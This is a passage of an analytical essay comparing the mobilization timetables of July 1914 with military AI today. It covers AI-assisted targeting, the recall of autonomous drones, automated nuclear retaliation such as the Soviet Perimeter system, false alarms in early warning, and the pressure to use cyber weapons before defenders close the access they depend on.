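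Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, a prediction that looks weaker after the first day of the Iran war. His point about institutions holds up better. A staff that feeds data to Maven needs common formats, set roles and a regular daily cycle, and Levy found that routines like these limited leaders in 1914. Changing the staff's routines takes much longer than changing the target list they produce, which may take seconds.

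### Tempo and delegated authority

A force can come to depend on the software that makes it fast. In one Army corps, 20 people using software did the work of 2,000. If the army reassigned the other 1,980 and the software then began to give doubtful results, the commander could not go back to the old method, because 20 people working by hand would do about one per cent of the work. He would have to keep using software he distrusted or nearly stop fighting while the enemy carried on. Schelling described the same choice for a government that halts its trains halfway.

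A state can still pause, and it loses much less by doing so before the shooting starts. It also loses less if both sides stop together, although neither can easily see whether the other's software is still running.

Authority delegated in advance is harder to take back, and some weapons already have modes in which they fire without human approval. Communication is the weak point in any recall. Wilhelm's halt order reached Trier by wire, and soldiers drove over the border to deliver it. A commander can recall an armed drone only while it has a radio link, and enemies try hard to jam those links. Someone must therefore decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should turn back, circle or continue its attack. If it is set to continue, the commander can't stop it once the link fails, and the enemy may choose when that happens.

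In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle of "governability." According to Mishra and colleagues, it requires designers to anticipate unintended consequences and build in ways to switch a system off. An off switch helps a president only if the signal reaches the system and the president can accept the military consequences of using it.

The American armed forces plan to use many more such weapons. In September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it. The command needs legislation. The officials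 running the project wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

These powers cover matters such as buying equipment, and the sentence does not permit any drone to fire. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, acquisition and the choice of commander, but not how to recall the weapons. The Pentagon may deal with recall elsewhere, so its absence from a single page shows little. But the project has fixed dates for fielding the force, and recall will be harder to add later, as an eastern plan was for Germany in August 1914.

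### A response that nobody can stop

A government may want a military plan that cannot be halted. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three of them would then fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch all the remaining missiles. Some version may still be in service.

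Perimeter kept people in the process, but the power to refuse moved from the head of state to three officers underground. A reasonable argument for the system is that a leader who knows his country will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This eases the pressure to launch before the weapons are destroyed, whereas the German plan for Liège increased the pressure to act early. But the system might act on a false reading at the one time when nobody senior can correct it.

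The Soviet Union did not advertise Perimeter, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to frighten anyone else. A government that announced such a machine could use it as a threat. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the car. Delegating launch authority to a general works less well as a threat, because the general may lose his nerve. The political scientist Dan Reiter has written that a computer would be "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

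*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people would believe such a threat. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his troops there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

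They ran the experiment three times in Britain:

| | Participants | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; strong opposition 20 per cent against 10.9 |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but the difference could be chance |
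| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

The most puzzling result came from the members of Parliament, who thought the automated threat no more likely to end in nuclear use but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so took the safer course. The politicians may also have found it easier to explain backing down to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The study did not test either explanation.

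The second experiment comes closest to addressing whether a plan can be halted. In the first, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the second because a real system might have an override. The effect on people's willingness to attack was then no longer statistically significant. A threat may well lose force once people suspect that someone can still call it off, but this single result is weak evidence for that.

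All three studies asked people about an imaginary crisis after telling them for certain that the machine was on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this, and might be lying. Even under these favourable conditions, 42 to 47 per cent of the first group supported attacking. The public samples also thought an accident was more likely with automation, by more than 13 points in the first study. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but warn that other states may be tempted by them.

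Yanushkevich was also tempted, on a smaller scale, to make a decision irreversible when he talked of smashing his telephone. But he wanted to stop his own Tsar from cancelling mobilization, and Berlin knew nothing about it, so cutting himself off would have made mobilization harder to halt without doing more to deter Germany. A government that secretly gives its weapons permission to fire would make the same mistake.

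Some governments have ruled out the extreme case, in which AI has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. US law calls for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, and President Biden and President Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have that authority, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Britain and France have also made public commitments, but Russia has not. None of these measures covers the conventional weapons that a new drone command would field.

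### Evidence that would settle the question

A historian with the railway maps could test Staabs's claim by simulating his timetable with the lines, wagons and depots that Germany had in the east in 1914. If four armies could have arrived with their ammunition, Moltke was wrong about the trains, which strengthens the case that leaders chose the war. If the supplies would have arrived a week late, Moltke was closer to the truth than Staabs allowed.

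For modern forces, the best evidence would come from exercises in which a commander orders a halt without warning, mid-operation and with some radio links jammed. Observers would record how long the last unit took to stop and how much ground or equipment was lost because of the halt. In a second exercise, they would switch off the software for a day and measure how much of the staff's work still got done. A force that stopped within minutes and could still do half that work by hand would have little in common with the armies of 1914, but one that needed hours to stop, or could not work at all without the software, would be constrained much as those armies were by their mobilization timetables.

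Three kinds of records from the Iran war would help in assessing human review: the minutes officers spent on each target, the share of recommendations they rejected, and the Pentagon's findings on Minab. If officers approved almost everything however little time they had, their approval was probably a formality, though a low rejection rate could also mean that the recommendations were good. Investigators could test which explanation is right by planting known errors in the recommendations during an exercise and counting how many the officers caught.

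The last piece of evidence is the list of plans. Heads of government can ask, as Wilhelm could have in 1913, which limited options the staff keeps ready and when someone last revised each one. They can also ask what every weapon does when it loses contact.

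## Does automated early warning lengthen or shorten the time to decide?

Whether a leader tries to halt his army depends partly on what he believes the other side is doing. In July 1914 governments learned this from spies, attachés and train passengers, and confirming their reports could take a day or two. Satellites now detect a missile launch within minutes, and AI can search far more of their data than analysts can. Earlier warning has sometimes given leaders longer to think, but in 1914 it gave German generals a reason to hurry.

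### What Berlin knew in July 1914

Van Evera estimates that governments noticed their rivals' secret measures within 6 to 18 hours, which left a lead of two to four days at most. This estimate covers only the first signs, and certainty took longer. German officers needed up to two days to be sure of Russia's first preparations and about two days to discover France's. Russia's general mobilization, which used call-up posters, came to light in under a day.

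Russian ministers hid less of their mobilization than they had hoped. On 26 July the French ambassador in St Petersburg told Paris that the Warsaw, Vilna and St Petersburg military districts were preparing in secret, and he later reported that the first steps of general mobilization were also secret. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Germany could also do much of the work quietly by calling up reservists through personal notices, and that Russia could offset this only by starting in good time. A minister who thinks both sides can hide their first steps has reason to go first, because he may gain a lead and may already be behind. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, thought this belief in secrecy may have made Sazonov more willing to order general mobilization.

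The French had the same fear, and a delayed telegram made it worse. Their ambassador in Berlin wrote on 21 July about preliminary German measures, but his message reached Joffre only on the 28th. Joffre concluded that Germany had been preparing for at least seven days, and he took his agents' failure to find anything as a sign that the Germans were good at hiding their preparations. Germany did not tell France of any such measures until the 29th.

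Russian officers also feared a repeat of 1912, when, in Van Evera's account, Austria-Hungary mobilized in Galicia without their noticing. But according to Russian military archives described in an article in *Zbornik Janković* (2019), a spy known as Agent No. 25 sent at least five timely messages about that crisis in November and December 1912. Both accounts could be true if the spy's reports stayed with a few staff officers and never reached the commanders on the frontier. If so, the army still feared surprise even though it had a well-placed spy.

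German intelligence did better. Ulrich Trumpener reconstructed its work in *War Premeditated?* (1976) from surviving records and an unpublished history by one of its officers. From 25 July the army's intelligence service sent agents called "tension travellers" on short trips into Russia to look for military movements. One of them, back from his second trip to Warsaw by 30 July, had seen troop trains heading from Kiev toward the Austrian border. A special board compiled the reports and issued a summary each day from 27 to 30 July, apparently at around four in the afternoon.

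The first summary contained a serious mistake, listing Kiev and Odessa as under mobilization orders two days before Russia issued any. The error came mainly from the German military attaché in St Petersburg, and his French colleague made it too. Even so, Trumpener concludes that the German army had "considerably more, and better, information" about Russia's preparations than the published diplomatic documents suggest.

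This information did not calm anyone in Berlin. In his memorandum of 29 July, Moltke summarized the reports. Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve army corps in the south, while Austria-Hungary had called up eight against Serbia. Russia was taking similar steps opposite the German border, and France seemed to be preparing as well. Moltke expected that the Russian army could advance within days of an official mobilization, and he wanted to know as soon as possible whether Russia and France would risk war. Germany put that question to both in its ultimatums of 31 July.

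Trachtenberg, in the forum published by Jervis and colleagues, concludes from this research that the German generals pressed for action mainly because of what they were learning about Russia, whereas Fischer had thought they simply wanted to keep to their timetable. Trumpener more cautiously finds the generals' clamour "perhaps a bit more understandable". Moltke had wanted an early war since 1912, so the reports on Russia may have given him arguments for war more than a motive. The arguments still mattered, because he had to persuade a chancellor who was more willing to wait.

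Good warning had this effect because the German war plan depended on a slow Russia, and each accurate report of Russian progress meant that Germany's lead was shrinking. Bethmann Hollweg used his knowledge of the preparations to warn Russia on 26 and 29 July, but the Russians went on preparing. The Russian government, by contrast, had poor information. If Sazonov had been sure that Germany was not secretly calling up reservists, he would have lost one of his arguments for general mobilization on 30 July. Better warning might therefore have slowed Russia down, although it hurried Germany. A report of an enemy's preparations gives a government more time to decide if it can safely respond late, and Moltke did not think Germany could.

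### Half an hour from launch to impact

During the Cold War, a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour. The radars of the early 1960s could give roughly 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Later satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust, raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes. Radars watching for missiles fired from submarines just off the American coast gave only three to seven minutes.

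Satellites added ten minutes or more of warning, but the president gained little of this time. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Officers needed the rest of the half hour before the warheads landed to check the warning, find and brief the president, and get his order to the missile crews.

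The extra minutes did let officers check one kind of sensor against another. Ground radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite has picked up the launch. Officers with both can wait to see whether the radar also detects a missile.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. It also appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile force. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Six minutes later, officers had checked the satellites and established that they were not detecting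 any launches. The Pentagon told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

One such alarm nearly reached the president, according to Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), an arms control specialist, dates them to 3 June 1980.

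The June alarms had a different cause. NORAD's computers routinely sent the other headquarters messages listing zero attacking missiles. On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos, so commanders read that first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific forces' command aircraft took off for reasons that are still unclear. Commanders went no further because satellites and radars had detected no launches. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail in tests. Pavel Podvig tried to reconstruct both alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and found that the accounts still differ in places.

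Soviet officers had less reliable equipment and were working in a more frightening year. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension of September 1983, when new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, a warning bunker south of Moscow received a satellite report of an American launch, followed by four more. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that an American first strike would have been a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing. Russia Matters explains that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as launches.

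The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. Chatham House notes that if he had passed the warning on as real, the next step could have been a preliminary command to prepare the chain of command for a launch order. Somebody above him would still have had to give that order, with only minutes to consider it.

In January 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Russian leaders had to judge within minutes whether this was an attack, and the alert ended once officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, Dennis Phua cites this case and Petrov's as evidence that time for reassessment matters.

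After the American alarms, Brown warned Carter to expect more, but he thought the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less confident. He thinks officers might have launched the bombers, or done something worse, if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or an acute crisis in relations. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless operators to avoid admitting that the command system had deeper faults.

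Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear planning, saw a related danger in the war plans. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Earlier safeguards had included confirming that an attack was happening. A government that plans to launch before the warheads land cannot wait for the best evidence, which would be the explosions. More accurate sensors relieve this use-it-or-lose-it pressure only if their results arrive before the government must decide whether to launch.

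Reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own, which could start a chain reaction. An official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen, but said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. Russia and Germany had alarmed each other with their precautions over several days in 1914, while American bomber crews starting their engines could have alarmed Moscow within minutes.

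### How often an alarm is right

Officers in these cases were right to doubt the alarm, and doubt is usually reasonable because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be on average one real attack and about 100 false alarms. Any single alarm would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

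The figure changes with the rate of false alarms and with how likely an attack was in the first place:

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | about 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | about 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 | about 91 per cent |

The second row shows a much more accurate system. In 274 years, its operators would face one false alarm instead of a hundred, so bombers would have fewer occasions to start their engines. But a leader would be more likely to act on its alarms, including a false one. In the earlier example of two governments, a leader had reason to strike once he thought the chance of being attacked was above 40 per cent. An alarm that is right half the time takes him past that point, whereas one that is right 1 per cent of the time leaves him far below it.

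Nobody could confirm such a low rate of false alarms either, because observing it would take centuries of operation. Between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980, the American system produced at least four false alarms in 211 days. That period was unusually bad, but engineers in early November would not have predicted it.

The third row shows a crisis. The equipment is no better than in the first row, and only the leader's estimate of the danger has changed. An alarm he could safely have doubted in a quiet year now looks very convincing, and he is right to find it so if his estimate is correct. But if fear has inflated his estimate and the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the alarm is right only about 9 per cent of the time. The governments of July 1914 exaggerated the preparations they detected, so leaders in a future crisis may also overestimate the danger before an alarm sounds.

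Petrov's second reason also fits the arithmetic. Suppose a ground radar as good as the satellite has had time to detect the missiles and shows nothing. It would miss a real attack only one time in a hundred, so the chance that the satellite's alarm is right falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Waiting a few minutes for the radar is therefore very useful, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. Sunlight on clouds, for example, can fool a satellite without affecting a radar. In November 1979, however, three headquarters displayed the same attack because all three used the same computers, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real.

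### What AI adds to warning

AI could cut false alarms by learning what sunlight, research rockets and faulty messages look like. Soviet engineers did this by hand after the 1983 false alarm, when they rewrote the satellite software to filter out reflections. But the next false alarm may have a new cause. The alarms described above came from a test program, a chip, clouds and a misplaced notice, and experience with any one of them would have been little help with the others. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to train their software on simulations and cannot measure how well it would recognize a real one.

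Armed forces already use AI to combine data from many sensors into one picture, a process officers call sensor fusion. Phua's examples include the American Maven system and a Singaporean command with its own AI centre. Fusion can help an analyst notice that a faint radar track and a satellite image belong to the same missile, but it could also hide disagreement between sensors. Petrov could compare a satellite that reported missiles with a radar that did not. An officer who saw only a combined score might never learn that the two conflicted, and would have to trust that the software had weighed them well. Designers can avoid this by showing each sensor's reading beside the combined score, though officers would need a few more seconds to read the screen.

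An opponent might also interfere with a warning system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to the recommendations collected by Erskine, lists three ways AI could lead a government to mistakenly use force: poor training, data deliberately corrupted by another state, and unexpected interactions between two AI systems. She advises governments not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. It is hard to tell whether machines would be more accurate at nuclear warning, because there have been few false alarms and no real attacks to judge by.

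Several nuclear powers have promised to leave the decision to launch to people, but officials have said less about AI's role in the warnings those people will receive. Benjamin Zala, in the same collection, treats AI in launch decisions and AI in early warning as separate risks, and wants governments to limit what they use AI-assisted warning data for. He would prioritize using it to work out how to evade an incoming attack and to check compliance with arms control. He also wants non-nuclear allies to assess the risks of AI in their own early-warning work, since a nuclear power may act on the intelligence they supply. Luba Zatsepina, another contributor, expects competition for better AI in nuclear command to become an arms race. A government in such a race would find it hard to accept Zala's limits if it suspected its rival had not accepted them.

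### Finding weapons that hide

Warning systems are built to detect attacks, but the same methods can find the weapons a state relies on for retaliation. Mobile missile launchers survive by moving and submarines by staying quiet, so an attacker's main problem is finding them. Analysts who search satellite images by hand may take hours to find a launcher, and by then it has driven away. AI could cut that to minutes.

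Suppose a launcher moves at 50 kilometres an hour and can go in any direction. If an attacker needs an hour to find it in an image and the attacker's missile takes another half hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 75 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 17,700 square kilometres. If software finds it in ten minutes, the radius falls to 33 kilometres and the area to about 3,500 square kilometres, which is still far too much for one warhead to cover. Faster analysis cannot shorten the missile's flight, which now accounts for most of the launcher's head start. An attacker who could track the launcher continuously and steer the missile in flight would remove most of this protection.

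Real launchers also keep to roads and hide in tunnels, and submarines are much harder to find than trucks. Horowitz and colleagues doubted in 2019 whether any attacker could locate and destroy nearly all of them at once. Zala is concerned with how secure a state feels. He points out that precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons already make nuclear deterrence more fragile. A state that believes an enemy can track its launchers might fear losing them to conventional missiles before anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

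Such a state would want to act on earlier and weaker warnings. It might send its launchers out of their bases at the first sign of trouble, which would protect them but look to other states like preparation for an attack. It might also decide to launch as soon as its sensors reported incoming missiles. Either way, its leaders would have less time to decide than before, even if their warning systems had improved. AI would give leaders more time if, as Zala also thinks possible, it helped a state detect threats to its own forces, because a navy that finds no sign of pursuit can wait.

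### Warning and understanding

Even a perfect sensor shows a government only what is happening. The government also needs what Phua calls understanding, which means working out what an opponent intends, consulting allies and judging how its own response will look. Software can sort data in seconds, but he expects understanding to remain slow.

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's new president took office, China held a military exercise around the island. Taiwan reported large numbers of Chinese aircraft and ships, so governments had warning, but they still could not tell whether China was sending a political message, trying to intimidate Taiwan or rehearsing an attack.

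An American case from the Cold War is even clearer, because the sensors worked correctly and only the purpose of a missile was in doubt. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Soviet Union had launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands the night before. Launches from there were not unusual, but the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened an emergency conference to assess the threat, then ended it.

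Phua argues mainly that governments need less confidence to respond to a military movement than to interpret it. A leader who is unsure what a movement means may reasonably decide that doing nothing is riskier than a limited precaution, such as moving ships or raising readiness. If the other side sees the precaution, both governments have something new to interpret. Faster warning leads to earlier precautions but does not speed up interpretation. Phua does not want slower warning systems and accepts that delay can be dangerous.

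The commentary is short and contains no new data, but the evidence from 1914 supports it. On 29 July Moltke was largely right about which Russian districts were preparing. He was much less reliable on why, and described Russia as having cleverly arranged for Germany to take the blame. Another day's reports from Warsaw would have given him more detail about troop trains but no evidence of whether Sazonov would accept a compromise. This limits the argument that faster staff work gives leaders more time, since Moltke's staff could have produced summaries every hour and still not known whether Sazonov would compromise.

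Historians could test part of this in the archives, because the German intelligence summaries of July 1914 and many of the generals' demands for action are dated. If the demands grew sharper after each summary, the reports were probably driving them. If Moltke and Falkenhayn pressed equally hard before the reports came in, that would suggest they used the reports to justify what they already wanted.

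To answer this question, modern governments would need to open their warning logs, at least to each other. The logs would need to show how many minutes passed between the first detection and the moment officers dismissed an alarm, what the forces did in that time, and how both changed after new software arrived. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. If the logs show he was right, officers had learned to check before they acted, and a government could compare those years with the first years of AI-assisted warning.

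Exercises could test whether officers make worse decisions when sensor fusion hides disagreements between sensors. Two groups would face the same false alarm, of a type new to their software. One group would see each sensor's reading separately, and the other would see only a combined score. If the second group dismissed the alarm as often and as quickly as the first, the worry about hidden disagreements would be mostly theoretical. For mobile missiles, the evidence would come from how states behave as tracking improves. A government that routinely keeps more launchers on the road can wait out a warning, while one that prepares to fire on the first report leaves its leaders only the missiles' flight time to decide.

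## Do cyber weapons have to be used early or lost?

A government may have time to check a warning and still feel hurried because a weapon it is counting on could stop working. In 1914, German officers worried in this way about losing the use of the tunnels and bridges of Liège, and officers who plan cyberattacks have the same worry almost all the time. Their weapons depend on access to the opponent's network, through a software flaw or a foothold already gained. The opponent can close off that access at any time, sometimes by installing a routine update without knowing that anyone was relying on the flaw.

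### A weapon that the other side can repair

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton (2020) explains why cyber weapons are hard to keep in reserve. Attackers have to tailor sophisticated malicious software to one target, so they cannot easily replace it. They usually cannot test its effects, because a test might reveal it. Once defenders find the software, they remove it from the network and fix the flaw it exploits, which makes it useless.

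Railway schedules lasted much longer than cyber weapons do. France and Russia knew the outline of the German plan for years but could not disable it. They could only lay more track and train more men, while the German general staff kept revising its timetables.

An attacker who holds an access for later therefore risks losing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has a 10 per cent chance of closing it in any month. The chance that it still works is then about 53 per cent after six months and 28 per cent after a year. But the chance of losing it during a two-week crisis is only about 5 per cent, so a leader who has already waited a year has little reason to rush to use it.

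An attack may also show the defender the vulnerability, and an intruder who had been quietly reading the network's messages then loses that source. According to Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, the value of this intelligence can make leaders reluctant to attack. Access can therefore be worth more to a government that does not use it to attack, unlike a railway timetable, which was useful only when carried out.

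The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay describe a different danger, the "cyber commitment problem". A government with secret access to an opponent's computer systems can hardly use it as a threat, because the opponent would look for it. According to the summary in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), the government may instead try to exploit its advantage through visible military threats, by putting forces on alert or moving them toward the crisis before the access disappears. The timing of ship and troop movements would then depend partly on how long the software flaw was expected to remain usable. Access that can blind the enemy also lowers the threshold for striking first, but only while it works, so an attack may look worthwhile one week and not the next.

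### What AI does to the life of a flaw

An attacker who gets into a network through a software flaw usually loses that access after somebody finds the flaw, the software's maker writes a fix and the network's owner installs it. AI is speeding up the finding and fixing. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. If a state had been saving one of those flaws for a war, it lost the flaw even though nobody was targeting that state.

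Installing security fixes still depends on people and budgets. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, even hackers linked to states often get in through flaws whose available fixes the owner has not installed in time.

Attackers can also find new ways in more quickly. The NCSC warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw being disclosed and first being used in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes systems that work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week later, according to KBY Technologies'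 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded by telling organizations to install fixes within hours.

Whether this makes leaders hurry depends on whether an attacker can replace a lost access before the crisis ends. The figures below are invented.

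| | Chance of losing the access in a two-week crisis | Chance of replacing it in time | Chance of ending the crisis without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery of flaws | 5 per cent | 0 | 5 per cent |
| Faster repair, slow replacement | 20 per cent | 0 | 20 per cent |
| Faster repair, fast replacement | 20 per cent | 75 per cent | 5 per cent |

Attackers come under more pressure to use cyber weapons early if defenders gain more speed than they do, but not if both gain equally. In its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own the networks and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

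The pressure to use a cyber weapon early probably differs from network to network. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. An attacker locked out of a neglected network can soon find another way in, but replacing lost access to a well-run network may take months, so the attacker has the most reason to use that access while it lasts. Acton thinks the networks that serve nuclear forces are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere. If so, the pressure to attack early would be strongest against nuclear networks, where an attack is most dangerous.

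The attacks of autumn 2026 are poor evidence about such networks. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, whereas a state would want its wartime access to stay hidden. As of 3 November, British officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is consistent with the later report if the attackers mostly used weaknesses that owners had left unfixed for years.

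### Spying that looks like an attack

Acton worries most about a defender who discovers an intruder in its networks during a crisis. He uses "entanglement" to describe how nuclear and conventional forces have come to depend on each other's equipment. The United States uses some of the same early-warning and communications systems in both kinds of war, and China and Russia may do so too. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. An attacker in a conventional war therefore has good military reasons to break into networks that its opponent also needs for nuclear warning. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argued that this would be true of both sides in a war between the United States and China or Russia.

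Even an intruder with a purely defensive purpose could cause alarm. Suppose one government enters another's command network only to check that it is not preparing a nuclear launch. The second government finds the intruder's software and has to work out what it is for, which may take longer than the crisis allows. Even if analysts establish that the software can only copy data, they still have reason to worry, because the flaw that let it in could let in something destructive and the copied data might include the locations of mobile missile launchers.

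A government that finds an intruder in its network knows that at least one defence has failed, whereas it usually cannot tell whether camouflage has hidden its launchers from satellites. China or Russia might then fear for its nuclear forces and feel pressure of its own to use them before they are lost. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but if it believed that Russia was blinding its early-warning system, it might expect a nuclear attack to follow. American policy published in 2018 kept open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

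A government can also blame the wrong culprit, or suspect an attack when there was none. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, according to Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. A government that feared hackers might have taken the unexplained chip fault of June 1980 for sabotage. Acton adds that operators might prefer that explanation if their superiors would otherwise blame them.

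Most of this is hypothetical. The 1998 case is real, but it involved a mistaken suspicion of a country without nuclear weapons. Acton also doubts that any cyberattack could permanently shut down an opponent's nuclear command. He thinks it could at best be a "pause button", since nuclear states probably have several command systems and some non-electronic methods.

Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) refines the argument by looking at how networks are built. Modern warning systems use so many types of sensor that disabling one achieves little, and an attacker would need a separate way into each. The weak points are the few centres that combine the data, often with AI, for both conventional and nuclear commanders. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack would feed false information into such a centre instead of shutting it down, because officers who found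 one false report might stop trusting any of them.

Schneider also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. That caution takes time, which an attacker about to lose its access may not want to give the other side. Gavin adds that a side blinded in this way may find it harder to end a war, since it cannot see how the fighting is going and may assume the worst.

### Programs that fire back

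If attacks arrive faster than people can respond, defenders will want software to respond for them. An early example is MonsterMind, a secret plan that Edward Snowden described to the magazine Wired in 2014. Snowden was a former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. According to his account, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would watch internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack.

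Programs that block attacks had existed for decades, but MonsterMind, a planned NSA system, would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to a Wired passage reproduced in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden*. Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through computers in innocent countries and can disguise where they come from. The account rests on his word and describes a plan, so it does not show that the NSA ever switched such a system on.

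Automatic counterattacks are riskier than automatic blocking because they depend on identifying the attacker. A program can block an attack without identifying its source, and if it makes a mistake, it cuts off some harmless traffic. Acton cites research showing that attribution becomes more accurate as investigators spend more time on it, but an instant counterattack leaves no time to investigate. If a third country attacked the United States through computers in China, and an American program struck those computers within a second, Chinese officials would see an unprovoked American attack. If China had a similar program, it could strike back before anyone in either capital had read a report, which would be a small version of a flash war.

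One reason for governments to avoid automatic counterattacks is that access to an opponent's network is perishable. A counterattack might use up access that had taken months to gain, in response to an intrusion that a block would have stopped. Retaliating with cheap, replaceable tools would avoid this loss, and AI may be making such tools more common.

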